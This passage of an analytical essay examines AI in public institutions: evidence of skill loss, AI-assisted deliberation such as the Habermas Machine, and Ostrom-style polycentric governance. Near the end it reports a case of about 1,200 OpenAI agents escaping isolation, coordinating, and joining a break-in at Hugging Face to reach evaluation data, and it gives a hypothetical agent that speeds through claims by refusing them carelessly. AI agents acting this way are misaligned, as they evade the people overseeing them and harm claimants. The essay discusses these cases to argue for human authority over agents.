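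Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they describe three kinds of damage. When people hand tasks to AI, they stop practising their skills and passing them on to colleagues. When AI makes choices, its rules are harder to see, and people lose occasions to question and revise them. When people deal with AI instead of one another, they lose the trust and the habit of disagreement that an institution needs in order to change.

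The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. An early draft of the article cites a survey in which office workers reported how much critical thinking they did when they used AI, which shows only what they believed about their own thinking. Another survey asked people who had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues how they now saw those colleagues. About half thought them less capable, and 42% thought them less trustworthy, but they may have been reacting more to careless work than to AI. The draft also relies on press reports about DOGE and about an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration that reportedly invented studies. It is hard to tell how much of the damage DOGE did came from AI and how much from its wider methods. None of this evidence compares similar institutions with and without AI over several years. The colonoscopy study that seems to show experienced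 doctors losing skill is disputed.

The argument is also hard to test, because both success and failure count as damage. People lose skills when AI is right and have to repair its mistakes when it is wrong. Both effects are plausible, but an institution would need to know how large they are and whether AI's benefits outweigh them.

Even sympathetic readers narrow the claim. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, calls the article one of the most powerful he has read in years, but wants "Generative" added to its title because it criticizes current approaches, not every possible AI. Paul Horwitz, reviewing it for the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, praises its attention to how institutions work from the inside, but points out that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling long before these systems arrived. He suggests that AI may be speeding up that decline.

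Horwitz also discusses a response by Andrew Perlman, a law school dean who disclosed that Claude had helped him draft it. Perlman asks what the institutions are being compared with, since someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help. Horwitz sees a disagreement about method. Perlman weighs harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey call for precaution because they see the threat as catastrophic and irreversible. But a precautionary approach needs some evidence that the harm would be irreversible, and an agency that notices its officers losing skill can usually give them more practice.

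It has to notice first. An opinion article in Social Europe points out that institutions mostly measure output, which AI keeps high while people's abilities decline. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. Savings like this tempt managers to cut junior posts, where people learn to judge. The article proposes a "dependency index", the gap between how well staff perform with the system and without it:

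dependency index = assisted score − unassisted score

Suppose that officers decide 90% of test files correctly with the model and 80% without it, and that two years later the figures are 92% and 70%. Assisted accuracy has improved, but the index, which is the gap between the two scores, has risen from 10 to 22 points, mostly because the officers have become worse at deciding files without the model. The index can also rise when nobody has lost any skill. If a better model raises the assisted score to 98% while the unassisted score stays at 80%, the index is 18. An office should therefore report the unassisted score as well as the gap.

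Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose a procedure that would also provide these scores. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide by hand, as a benchmark for the machine's decisions. If the housing office set aside 5% of 40,000 requests, officers would decide 2,000 files a year. At the earlier prices of €80 per officer's decision and €20 per model decision, this would cost an extra €120,000. The office would get a check on the model, regular practice for its staff, and real files for new officers to learn on.

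### Human procedure as a flawed algorithm

Perlman's question about comparison is central to the case for automation. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that governments already run on algorithms. People can't observe how their own brains process information, and legislatures, courts and agencies combine people's decisions through set procedures. These human algorithms make mistakes and are far from transparent. A critic who calls a program biased or inscrutable therefore shows very little unless she also asks whether the officials it would replace are biased or inscrutable.

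On this view, an agency should choose whichever works better. Coglianese and Lai want officials to proceed carefully, case by case, without assuming that the digital algorithm is better. They want officials to ask whether the task meets the basic conditions for machine learning and whether the program would demonstrably improve on current practice. A hardship score, for example, needs a precise goal and enough old files with known outcomes. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further and suggests that responsible automation might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability, two core values of administrative law, better than the present system does.

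Much of the evidence from the courts supports this demand for equal treatment. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and magistrates in Harris County often disagreed about similar defendants. Defenders of deliberation tend to compare an actual program with an ideal tribunal whose members have read everything and listen to one another, but the mother is more likely to meet a tired officer with forty files to finish. If nobody in the office discusses her case, automating it takes no deliberation away from her.

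Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that human flaws do not show that machines will do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Coglianese and Lai could accept the first point, since they ask for proof of improvement in each case. The second raises a real difficulty, because an agency cannot tell which of two algorithms works better until it knows what counts as working. A council deciding what it owes to families with care costs is still choosing its aim, so there is no settled standard to score it against. And if an agency counts only errors, speed and cost, it will miss the value of an official who refuses an unlawful order. A fair comparison would have to include both that official and one who refuses a lawful order out of prejudice.

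### Which arguments rule out replacement?

The argument about conflicts of value is the only one that completely rules out replacing people with AI, and it applies to relatively few decisions. The council has to choose the aims of housing benefit, how much weight to give each kind of error, and how to respond to any hardship that raises a new conflict of values. Better prediction would not change this, because people's right to make these choices doesn't depend on how well they predict.

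Pasquale's argument requires that decisions be explained and open to appeal, so a program may issue the first decision if a named person can explain it, hear the family's objections and change the result. The argument would rule out replacing human decision-makers only if people have a right to another person's judgement for its own sake. The case for such a right is strongest where the state may imprison someone and very weak for decisions such as granting a fishing licence.

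The arguments about resistance and lost skill depend on facts that may change. Officials' resistance is worth more under a government that ignores the courts than in an agency where staff take bribes. Skill may decline quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on how much practice officials still get. An agency can measure any decline only while it still employs people who decide cases, so it should not dismiss them all before measuring it.

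## How can AI help a group deliberate without deciding for it?

A council that must decide for itself how much weight care costs deserve can still use AI for much of the work around the vote. Suppose the town is considering a deduction for care costs, and 1,000 residents write in about it. Councillors need to know how much care costs, what residents want and where they disagree. Someone then has to draft the regulation, and after the vote the council has to explain its decision to residents. AI can help at every step, but its output may include a choice that nobody on the council knows about.

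| Step | How AI can help | How the help can become a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Search laws, files and letters | It stops too early or searches for the wrong words |
| Hearing positions | Translate and summarise letters, add missing arguments | The summary leaves out a minority view |
| Finding disagreement | Group people who hold similar views | It merges groups that want different things |
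| Drafting | Propose wording | People argue about the draft and forget the alternatives |
| Deciding | Count votes, work out what each option costs | It recommends one option or shows only one |
| Giving reasons | Check stated reasons against the record | It supplies reasons that nobody had |

A program can also affect the outcome by choosing who takes part. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) cites the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate change. Its selection algorithm excluded people from Pacific Island states on grounds of fairness, although climate change affects those states more than most.

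### Reading 88,800 comments in 18 minutes

Gathering facts is the easiest step to hand over to AI, because people can check what it finds. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes STARA, a Stanford system that searches legislation. Ho and Martin tested it against a 43-page list of federal offices that Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a 2010 dissent. Breyer had used the list to show how many officials had legal protection against dismissal. In under an hour, STARA found 93% of the officials on his list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. A clerk can look up each of the eight in a few minutes.

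It is harder to check whether a program has taken everyone's views into account. Ho and Martin also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the public comments on a plan by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, to withdraw its environmental review regulations. The model had to find certain legal objections among the 88,800 comments and judge whether the council had answered them. In 18 minutes it downloaded more than 500,000 words of the comments and wrote a memo with quotations and exact references. Ho and Martin call the memo a strikingly useful starting point.

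But 500,000 words is fewer than six words per comment, so the model probably read only a small part of the comments. Ho and Martin inspected its searches and found that it had kept only the top ten results of each. If it had searched for "law professors" but not for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, it could have missed an issue that only the Sierra Club raised, and readers could not have learned of the omission from the memo alone.

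The same thing could happen with the town's 1,000 letters. If five of them mention night care for a disabled child and a program reads 100 at random, the chance that it sees none of the five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it missed them all, councillors would vote on a care deduction without hearing from the families who need it most.

Reading every letter doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who thought their view was in the minority than at representing the rest. The test covered only two questions, and people can be wrong about whether others share their view. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries change with the order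 in which a model receives the contributions. The town could summarise the letters several times in different orders and have a person look at any argument that appears in only some of the summaries.

AI can also add views to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments, the second with 2,611 people, in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. This widened the range of arguments even when participants knew the bot was AI. A council could use such a bot to bring up night care at a meeting that no carer could attend, though someone would still have to decide which arguments count as missing.

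### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

The best-known attempt to use AI for drafting is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group of about five people discusses a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

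1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winning statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
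6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The program uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The same model writes all 16 drafts, so some are likely to be near-duplicates, and the voting rule has to handle these. Suppose three members favour a care deduction and two oppose it, and three drafts support the deduction in slightly different words. If each supporter puts a different one of these first, each draft gets one vote, and a single draft against the deduction wins with two. The researchers chose the Schulze method, which prevents similar statements from splitting the vote in this way.

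The members make the final choice, but only among statements that have already won a predicted election. If the smaller model wrongly predicts a member's preferences, she may never see the draft she would have liked best.

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random to mediate, gave that person training, and paid a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The experiment left out the critique step, so it shows only that the machine writes somewhat better first drafts than briefly trained amateurs. The machine also wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators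 needed several minutes.

In three further sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine left some of them out. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

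To see whether groups became less divided, Tessler and colleagues asked members for their positions before and after and calculated

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

Average agreement rose by about eight points, on a scale where a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40, so the rise is roughly equal to one person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement did not change when 372 other people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Views converged in a similar way in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement, so the machine may not be essential to the effect.

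The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and an analysis of the texts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is better representation than in the summaries of 1,000 opinions, perhaps because members could object to a draft that overlooked them. The two studies measure representation differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Members' own positions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

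The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. Agreement rose again, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country increased from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and the machine does not check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief the group already held.

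An AI that drafts text well for a group may not be good at running the group's discussion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live group chats about how to divide money between charities. Participants rated their group's effectiveness 4.5 on average without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two AI versions.

### Is endorsing a statement the same as deliberating?

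In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He thinks they can find wording that everyone accepts without doing the work that makes deliberation valuable, such as facing a disagreement and learning what the other person cares about. He points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement but not whether group members came to respect, trust or understand one another. He also worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they think the machine is neutral.

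We can't answer him from the experiments, because nobody in them held a conversation. Even the 372 people who saw one another's opinions could only rate them, so the fact that they didn't shift is weak evidence about what happens when people talk. Members of the other groups received one another's reasons, but only after a program had rewritten them. A councillor might endorse the sentence "some residents have high care costs" without asking the mother what a night of care costs or what she gives up to pay for it.

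Private writing also prevents a confident speaker from dominating and spares members from disagreeing with a colleague in public. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose the personal relationships people form by meeting in person. They add that members may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a disagreement that remains. If so, the machine could help a group prepare well for a meeting without replacing it.

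Other critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives people a secondary role. The objection to consensus matters less for a town council than it might seem, since a council can vote without agreeing. But a council that asks for one statement may overlook the alternatives. It could instead ask for the best statement of each position, or use a platform such as Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on one another's comments and shows where they disagree.

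A later project, *Habermolt* (2026), would leave even less to people. It observes that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back, and it proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. This would let more people take part in some form, but it would replace the group's deliberation instead of supporting it. If the mother's representative debates with the councillors' representatives, no councillor hears her reasons or has the chance to change his mind.

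### Workshops that slowed people down

Ohren and colleagues instead made an AI system deliberately less convenient. They call their method "democracy-in-the-loop". In October and November 2024, they held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin on how the EU could support workers as AI changes the labour market. About 70 people took part, in groups of roughly 30, 12, 16 and 12.

Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4, but only through questions that the whole group had agreed on. A facilitator typed in each question and showed everyone the answer. The designers call such obstacles "meaningful frictions". Another friction was a 30-question quiz that sorted each participant into one of eight types, such as "technology enthusiast" or "worker advocate", which influenced how the chatbot framed its answers. Websites usually hide this kind of profiling, but here participants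 could see and discuss it. They could also see and select the chatbot's 30 sources. The chatbot answered with one-page policy papers in a flat official tone, which the designers hoped would provoke criticism.

Having to agree on a question led several groups to discuss what they wanted to know before they discussed solutions. Many participants said the eight types were crude and divisive. People in Kraków distrusted government sources, while some in Madrid doubted the news media. In both cities, participants asked about local problems that the chatbot could not help with. They argued about what its answers left out, and councillors ought to treat a summary of residents' letters the same way.

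The evidence comes from field notes and hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the team that designed the frictions also judged how well they worked. Ohren and colleagues report that participants met the frictions with curiosity instead of frustration, though some technical faults were merely frustrating. Half of the Brussels group came from policymaking bodies, the Kraków group were all economics students, and the Dublin group worked in technology and design. People like these may enjoy questioning a chatbot more than most residents would.

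The workshops show that such a process can run for a few hours with varied groups and needs skilled facilitators. They can't show that the frictions caused the critical discussion or led to better conclusions. A town could learn more by giving half of its discussion groups a shared chatbot and the other half private ones, planting the same error in some of the answers, and counting how many groups in each half notice it.

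### Answers, instructions and questions

*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) took a similar approach with individual users, comparing chatbots that gave them only instructions, only an answer, or both. Spatola's summary of the result, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

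The comparison is useful because everyone had a chatbot, so the differences reflect the kind of help rather than the use of AI. Spatola's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which an office would need to judge whether instructions are worth the extra time. The findings for individual users also may not apply to a group, whose members might correct one another or all trust the same wrong answer.

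AI can give a group questions to consider instead of answers. Ho and Martin gave a model the briefs and main precedents from *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, a case in a federal appeals court in Washington, and asked it for questions the judges might want to ask the lawyers. When they showed an audience at a judicial conference one real question and one generated question, people disagreed about which was which.

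However, sounding like a judge is a low standard for a question. The model's questions covered each issue in proportion to its share of the lawyers' briefs, whereas judges often use a hearing to probe what the lawyers have avoided. A judge who began with the model's list would therefore be letting the lawyers set her agenda. The model's questions also did not build on one another, although judges' questions often do. In a related test, where the model had to answer questions as a lawyer, its answer treated a false description of a precedent as true and built an argument on it.

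A judge can avoid most of these problems by writing her own questions first and then using the model's list to look for gaps. If the model suggests a question she has missed, she can check it against the briefs and decide whether to ask it. She still hears the lawyers' answers and forms her own view, so the model's influence stays small.

### A test of support

These cases suggest four conditions that an institution can check before it claims that AI only supports its deliberation.

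**People see the alternatives and the dissent.** The council should receive the main options and the strongest objections to each, with links to the original letters. An officer could test the program's summary by reading 50 random letters, listing every distinct argument and counting how many the summary includes. A random sample will often miss rare arguments, so the office should also publish the summary and ask residents what it left out. The Habermas Machine has a similar step, in which participants critique a draft group statement.

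**Group members form a view before they see the AI's.** Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote down their own opinions before they saw the AI's statements. Councillors could likewise each write a few lines on the care deduction before opening the AI's summary. Studies of human–AI teams found that people sometimes cling to a wrong first answer, so councillors should treat these lines as notes, not commitments.

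**They have the time and incentive to reject the output.** Suppose an officer has four hours for 20 files and needs two minutes to accept a recommendation but 40 minutes to reject one. She can reject at most five. If she disagrees with eight, she has to sign three decisions that she thinks are wrong. A council faces the same pressure if the program's draft is the only text ready before a deadline. Incentives also matter. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people in which a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it. An office can't give immediate feedback on real hardship decisions, but it can on practice files with known errors.

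**Members give their own reasons.** In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), like Pasquale, want a person to answer for every decision that exercises governing authority. A program may correct a councillor's grammar or point out errors in her figures. But she should be able to tell a resident why she voted against the care deduction, and answer a follow-up question, without opening the program's memo.

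The Habermas Machine meets the second condition. It also meets the third in an experiment where nothing depends on the result. It only partly meets the first, because members see a few winning statements but not one another's opinions. It does not meet the fourth unless members then explain their votes in their own words. A council could meet all four by opening a meeting with the machine's statements, showing members the original opinions, and giving them time to reject every statement.

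## What does polycentric governance say about where decisions should be made?

Even a council that deliberates well may be the wrong body to make a decision. Polycentric governance, an idea that grew out of an argument about American suburbs, divides decisions among several formally independent centres that overlap and take account of one another. A national ministry could settle the care deduction once for everybody, since families in the next town pay for night care too. Rents differ from street to street, which is a reason to leave the amount of the allowance to someone more local.

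### The case against one big government

A metropolitan area in the United States may contain many cities, counties and special districts. Mid-twentieth-century reformers complained of "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted to merge them into one large authority. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) replied that people should study how this arrangement worked before calling it a failure. If the separate governments compete, sign contracts with one another and have ways to settle disputes, they may function as a system with nobody in charge, but whether they do has to be checked in each place.

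They give four criteria for the right size of a public body:

- **Control.** The body's territory should contain the thing it has to control. Pasadena could do little about its smog, which covered much of southern California. Counties set up air pollution districts, and when even these proved too small, the state took a growing part.
- **Efficiency.** Some equipment pays only on a large scale. A small city can't justify its own machine for painting stripes on roads.
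- **Political representation.** The people affected should count in the decision. A city that releases its sewage downstream leaves out the people who live there, while a city of three million that plans a neighbourhood playground brings in almost everyone except the neighbours.
- **Self-determination.** In the United States, local voters usually decide whether to have a local government at all, and this tends to override the other three.

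The criteria often point to governments of different sizes for the same service. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren ease the conflict by separating provision from production. A government provides a service when it decides what people should get and pays for it, and produces the service when its own staff do the work. A town can provide mosquito control by hiring a firm to spray. The council could likewise define hardship itself and pay a company or a larger city to run the program.

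But the buyer has to be able to measure the result. A council can hold a contractor to a limit on air pollutants, but the quality of police work is much harder to measure, as the three scholars admit. How well a program recognises hardship is also hard to measure. The council can easily see how fast the program answers, but it has to read files to learn whether the program recognised a family in need.

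### Small police departments and large ones

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' claims by studying police departments. In the Indianapolis area, she and her students compared three small towns that had their own police with nearby neighbourhoods served by the city's much larger department. They chose neighbourhoods similar to the towns, so that differences in wealth or housing would not explain the results, and asked residents about crime and how the police had responded. Residents of the small towns generally reported better service.

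The researchers repeated the comparison elsewhere. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker studied five Black neighbourhoods in the Chicago area, some with their own police and some served by the city's, and warned against generalising from so few. Parks's *Victims' Satisfaction with the Police* describes a larger study of St. Louis in 1972, with 29 police agencies and 44 matched neighbourhoods. Across the series, the researchers found no large centralised department that did better on multiple indicators than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods.

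They then studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Efficiency was higher where many departments ran patrols and only a few ran radio communications and crime laboratories. This finding is useful to a benefit office because it means that the parts of one service can be very different sizes and need not all be small.

Elinor Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, attributes part of the large departments' weakness to lost local knowledge. Officers who drive rather than walk, and who change districts often, get to know fewer residents. In a survey of police in predominantly Black neighbourhoods of large cities, 89% knew at least six shopkeepers or clerks well enough to speak to, but a third did not know any important youth leaders. She also cites a study of police in New York. Of the patrolmen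 interviewed after some time in the field, 80% said that nobody could always follow the department's 400-page rulebook to the letter and still do the job efficiently. Yet 55% of those with two years' service said that a patrolman should never deviate from it, for his own good. Kentucky's judges may also have followed bail recommendations for their own good.

Her remedy was to have large and small police departments serve the same area, with outside audits and an independent agency for complaints. The evidence for it has limits, because much of it consists of what residents said about their police, and people who choose a small town may be easier to police or more likely to praise officers they know. Matching neighbourhoods on income and housing does not remove these differences.

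Community policing tries to rebuild officers' ties to a neighbourhood. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) notes that later research found it generally ineffective too, and attributes this to the strategic interplay between federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, a department may adopt local methods without becoming an independent centre of decision. But this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, since a supporter can always say that a failed system was not polycentric enough.

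### What can't be sent to the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general argument for local decisions in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which opposed central planning of the economy. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a ship about to sail half-empty or a machine standing idle. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but statistics compiled for a distant planner leave it out. Hayek concluded that those people should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

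AI weakens this argument in one respect. A ministry that once received a form with ten boxes can now have a model read the mother's letter and 40,000 others. The model can also capture some tacit knowledge, the skill people use without being able to explain it, because it can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. But the examples must contain the relevant facts. The managers at Peru's environmental agency probably beat the algorithm because they knew things about their staff that nobody had recorded.

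Other knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Suppose an officer telephones the mother's landlord and asks whether he would accept €100 less for six months if the office paid him directly. If he has never considered it, no database holds his answer. Similarly, if the officer offers the mother a choice between €310 a month and two nights of paid care a week, she may discover that she prefers the care. A model could predict both answers, but a prediction doesn't commit the landlord to anything. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could make the calls. The town would then have to decide what the agent has the authority to offer, which data alone can't settle.

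Hayek's argument is also weaker for local offices than for markets, because a trader who misreads local conditions loses money, while an officer who misjudges hardship usually loses nothing. The town therefore needs some other check on her. AI can also carry knowledge from the centre to local offices, as well as the other way. A small office can ask a model about court rulings that only the ministry's lawyers used to know. Cheaper AI could therefore help either the ministry or the town to decide well.

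### Who may change which rule

Elinor Ostrom's later work separates three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily decisions, such as paying a housing allowance to households with incomes below €2,000 a month. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules and how, for example by a council vote after a public hearing. Constitutional rules determine who may make collective-choice rules, as when a national law gives towns power over housing allowances.

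These levels help to locate a fault in an automated system. The wording of a model's prompt is an operational rule, and a technician who can rewrite it alone has a collective-choice power that nobody gave him. A better ChatGPT prompt would not have fixed the cancellation of the humanities grants, because the fault was at the constitutional level. DOGE took a decision that Congress had given to the agency's chair.

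Ostrom also identified eight design principles common to long-lasting communities that shared fisheries, forests or irrigation water without ruining them. Two concern who belongs to the group and whether outside authorities let it govern itself. The table applies the other six to the town's hardship program and lists violations from Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefit and the humanities grants.

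| Principle | In the hardship program | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with local conditions | The program uses local rents and care prices | Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over fortnights for people with irregular work |
| A say for those affected | Claimants and carers help to write the guidance | One official worded the question about 1,400 grants |
| Accountable monitoring | Auditors check a sample and report to the council and the public | The Australian department kept averaging after tribunal members had rejected it |
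| Graduated sanctions | A missing receipt brings a reminder, then a small deduction | Dutch parents could lose a year's benefit over a small undocumented payment |
| Cheap conflict resolution | One call reaches an officer who can correct the file | Australians had to find payslips that were several years old |
| Nested levels | The town corrects single errors, and a national body corrects those that recur across towns | Each Australian tribunal ruling helped one applicant |

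The principles do not transfer perfectly to a benefit office. Farmers who share a canal can easily see how much water their neighbours take, but claimants can't see one another's payslips. The office therefore needs paid monitors, and somebody has to monitor them. Farmers also both use the water and suffer from its overuse, whereas most of the people who pay for a housing allowance never claim it. Giving claimants the only say over its rules would leave out the taxpayers. The principles are a good guide to an office's likely faults, but nobody has shown that an office that satisfies all of them will decide better.

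### A house where residents can change the program

The principles were tried on a small scale in a nine-bedroom house in Los Angeles. *Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (Kronovet, Frey and DeSimone, 2025) reports on 18 months there, although its discussion gives the figure as 20 months of data. The house has no manager. Chore Wheel, a set of programs that residents use through the messaging service Slack, keeps track of chores, conduct and shared money.

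Every resident owes 100 points a month and earns them by doing chores. A chore gains points steadily until somebody does it. With N residents and a month of 30 days, the rule amounts to

value of a chore = s × (100N / 30) × t

where s is the chore's share of all points and t is the number of days since somebody last did it. Nine residents generate 30 points a day between them. If the dishes have a share of 20%, they gain 6 points a day. If cleaning the gutters has a share of 1%, it gains only 0.3 a day but is worth 18 points after two months, when somebody may finally find it worth the trouble.

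The residents control the shares. Someone who thinks the yard looks neglected can tell the program that the yard should rank above the dishes, without having to negotiate a new rota. The program combines her comparison with those of other residents to adjust the shares. The total is fixed, so extra points for the yard come out of other chores. Residents can also propose changes to the list of chores.

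People check whether chores have been done, and the program only adds up points and enforces the monthly total. Kronovet and colleagues call this "humans for sensing, machines for bookkeeping". When someone claims to have washed the dishes, for example, the claim appears in a shared channel and the others vote for or against it.

Sanctions are mild at first. Each resident starts with five symbolic hearts and loses some by earning too few points or by losing a challenge from another resident. To win, a challenger needs a majority and a minimum number of votes, and a challenger who fails loses hearts. Losing a few hearts costs no money, and the hearts return with time. Only serious or repeated violations lead to financial penalties, which the lease makes enforceable in court.

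Residents said they wanted to save shared money for large purchases, but under the existing rules they spent the whole balance every month. In spring 2024 the software gained separate named accounts, and savings began to build up in the one for major purchases, although it worked exactly like the general account. The label apparently changed what residents asked themselves before they approved a purchase.

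The house was 98% occupied and charged below-market rents. Residents spent two to four hours a month on chores and 90 minutes in a meeting, where they discussed whatever the software could not handle. The records include 567 chore claims, 255 changes in hearts and 551 purchases. About 42% of the residents made 80% of the purchases.

These results are encouraging but can't show that the software caused them. Cheap rooms in Los Angeles might fill under almost any chore system. Kronovet co-owns the house, lived there in its first year, and owns the company that does most of the software's development. He and his co-authors say they aren't making causal arguments from the data, and they ask how much of the success came from capable residents. They still conclude that such systems can work as well as or better than purely human ones. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with other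 houses.

The residents' power is also limited, because they can change the chores and the shares, but the financial penalties depend on a lease with an owner who also develops the program. A resident who objects can move out, whereas a family that objects to the hardship program would have to move to another town to take its claim to another office. The town could still copy part of the design by publishing the weight given to each kind of hardship and letting officers and claimants propose changes. It would need another way to check claims, because neighbours cannot see a night-care bill as they can a sink full of dishes.

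### Proposals for AI agents

Several writers now want to apply these ideas to AI agents. Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* summarises an article by Virgilio Almeida, Fernando Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, who argue that agents are both institutions and actors. An agent that handles hardship requests would be an institution because it structures what applicants can do, and an actor because it carries out decisions. They propose polycentric governance that holds people accountable both for defining what an agent is meant to do and for how it does it, but the proposal is untested.

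Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents. He adapts the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form divides a change in average performance into two parts:

change in performance = selection between groups + selection within groups

Suppose an insurer improves performance through selection between groups, by giving more work to departments whose decisions survive appeal. If each department gives more files to whichever agent closes them fastest, an agent that works quickly by refusing claims carelessly will handle a growing share of the files and make the department's decisions worse. A graduated sanction, such as sending an agent fewer files after each successful appeal, could reverse this. Harré offers a theoretical framework with illustrative cases, so it is unknown whether companies that followed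 it would do better.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with a case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. They divided tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose systems held information about their evaluation. The agents coordinated effectively towards a goal that nobody had authorised, so coordination among many centres is not good in itself.

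Törnberg therefore wants people to keep authority over the agents' purposes and limits. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions but treats them as hypotheses, because reputation may not influence an agent that can be copied or replaced. He proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. As an example, he describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the seven principles.

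### How systems with many centres fail

Dividing authority can leave nobody responsible. Suppose a ministry writes the benefit law, a town writes the guidance, a company runs the model and a county hears appeals. If the model misreads a mother's letter, the town can blame the company, and the company can blame the guidance. She needs one body that must answer her and correct the decision, whoever caused the error. That body can settle the matter with the others afterwards.

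One centre can also push its costs onto another. UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017) describes a paper led by Jack Mewhirter on "negative institutional externalities", in which a decision in one policy venue worsens results elsewhere. If the town saves €310 a month by refusing a family that then loses its home, and the county pays €1,800 a month to shelter them, the public loses a net €1,490 a month while the town's accounts improve. As in the sewage problem, the town decides without considering those who bear the cost.

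Powerful people can capture a small decision-making centre. The town's biggest landlord may sit on its council, and a large company can lobby whichever centre it expects to be most receptive. Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel have argued that polycentric systems can generate such dysfunctions from within, without an outside shock. But centralisation does not reliably solve the problem. Ostrom notes that police reformers wanted large professional departments partly to end corruption, and that an official inquiry then found corruption at every level of New York's police department. She suspects that the department's tight internal control protected the corruption from outside investigators.

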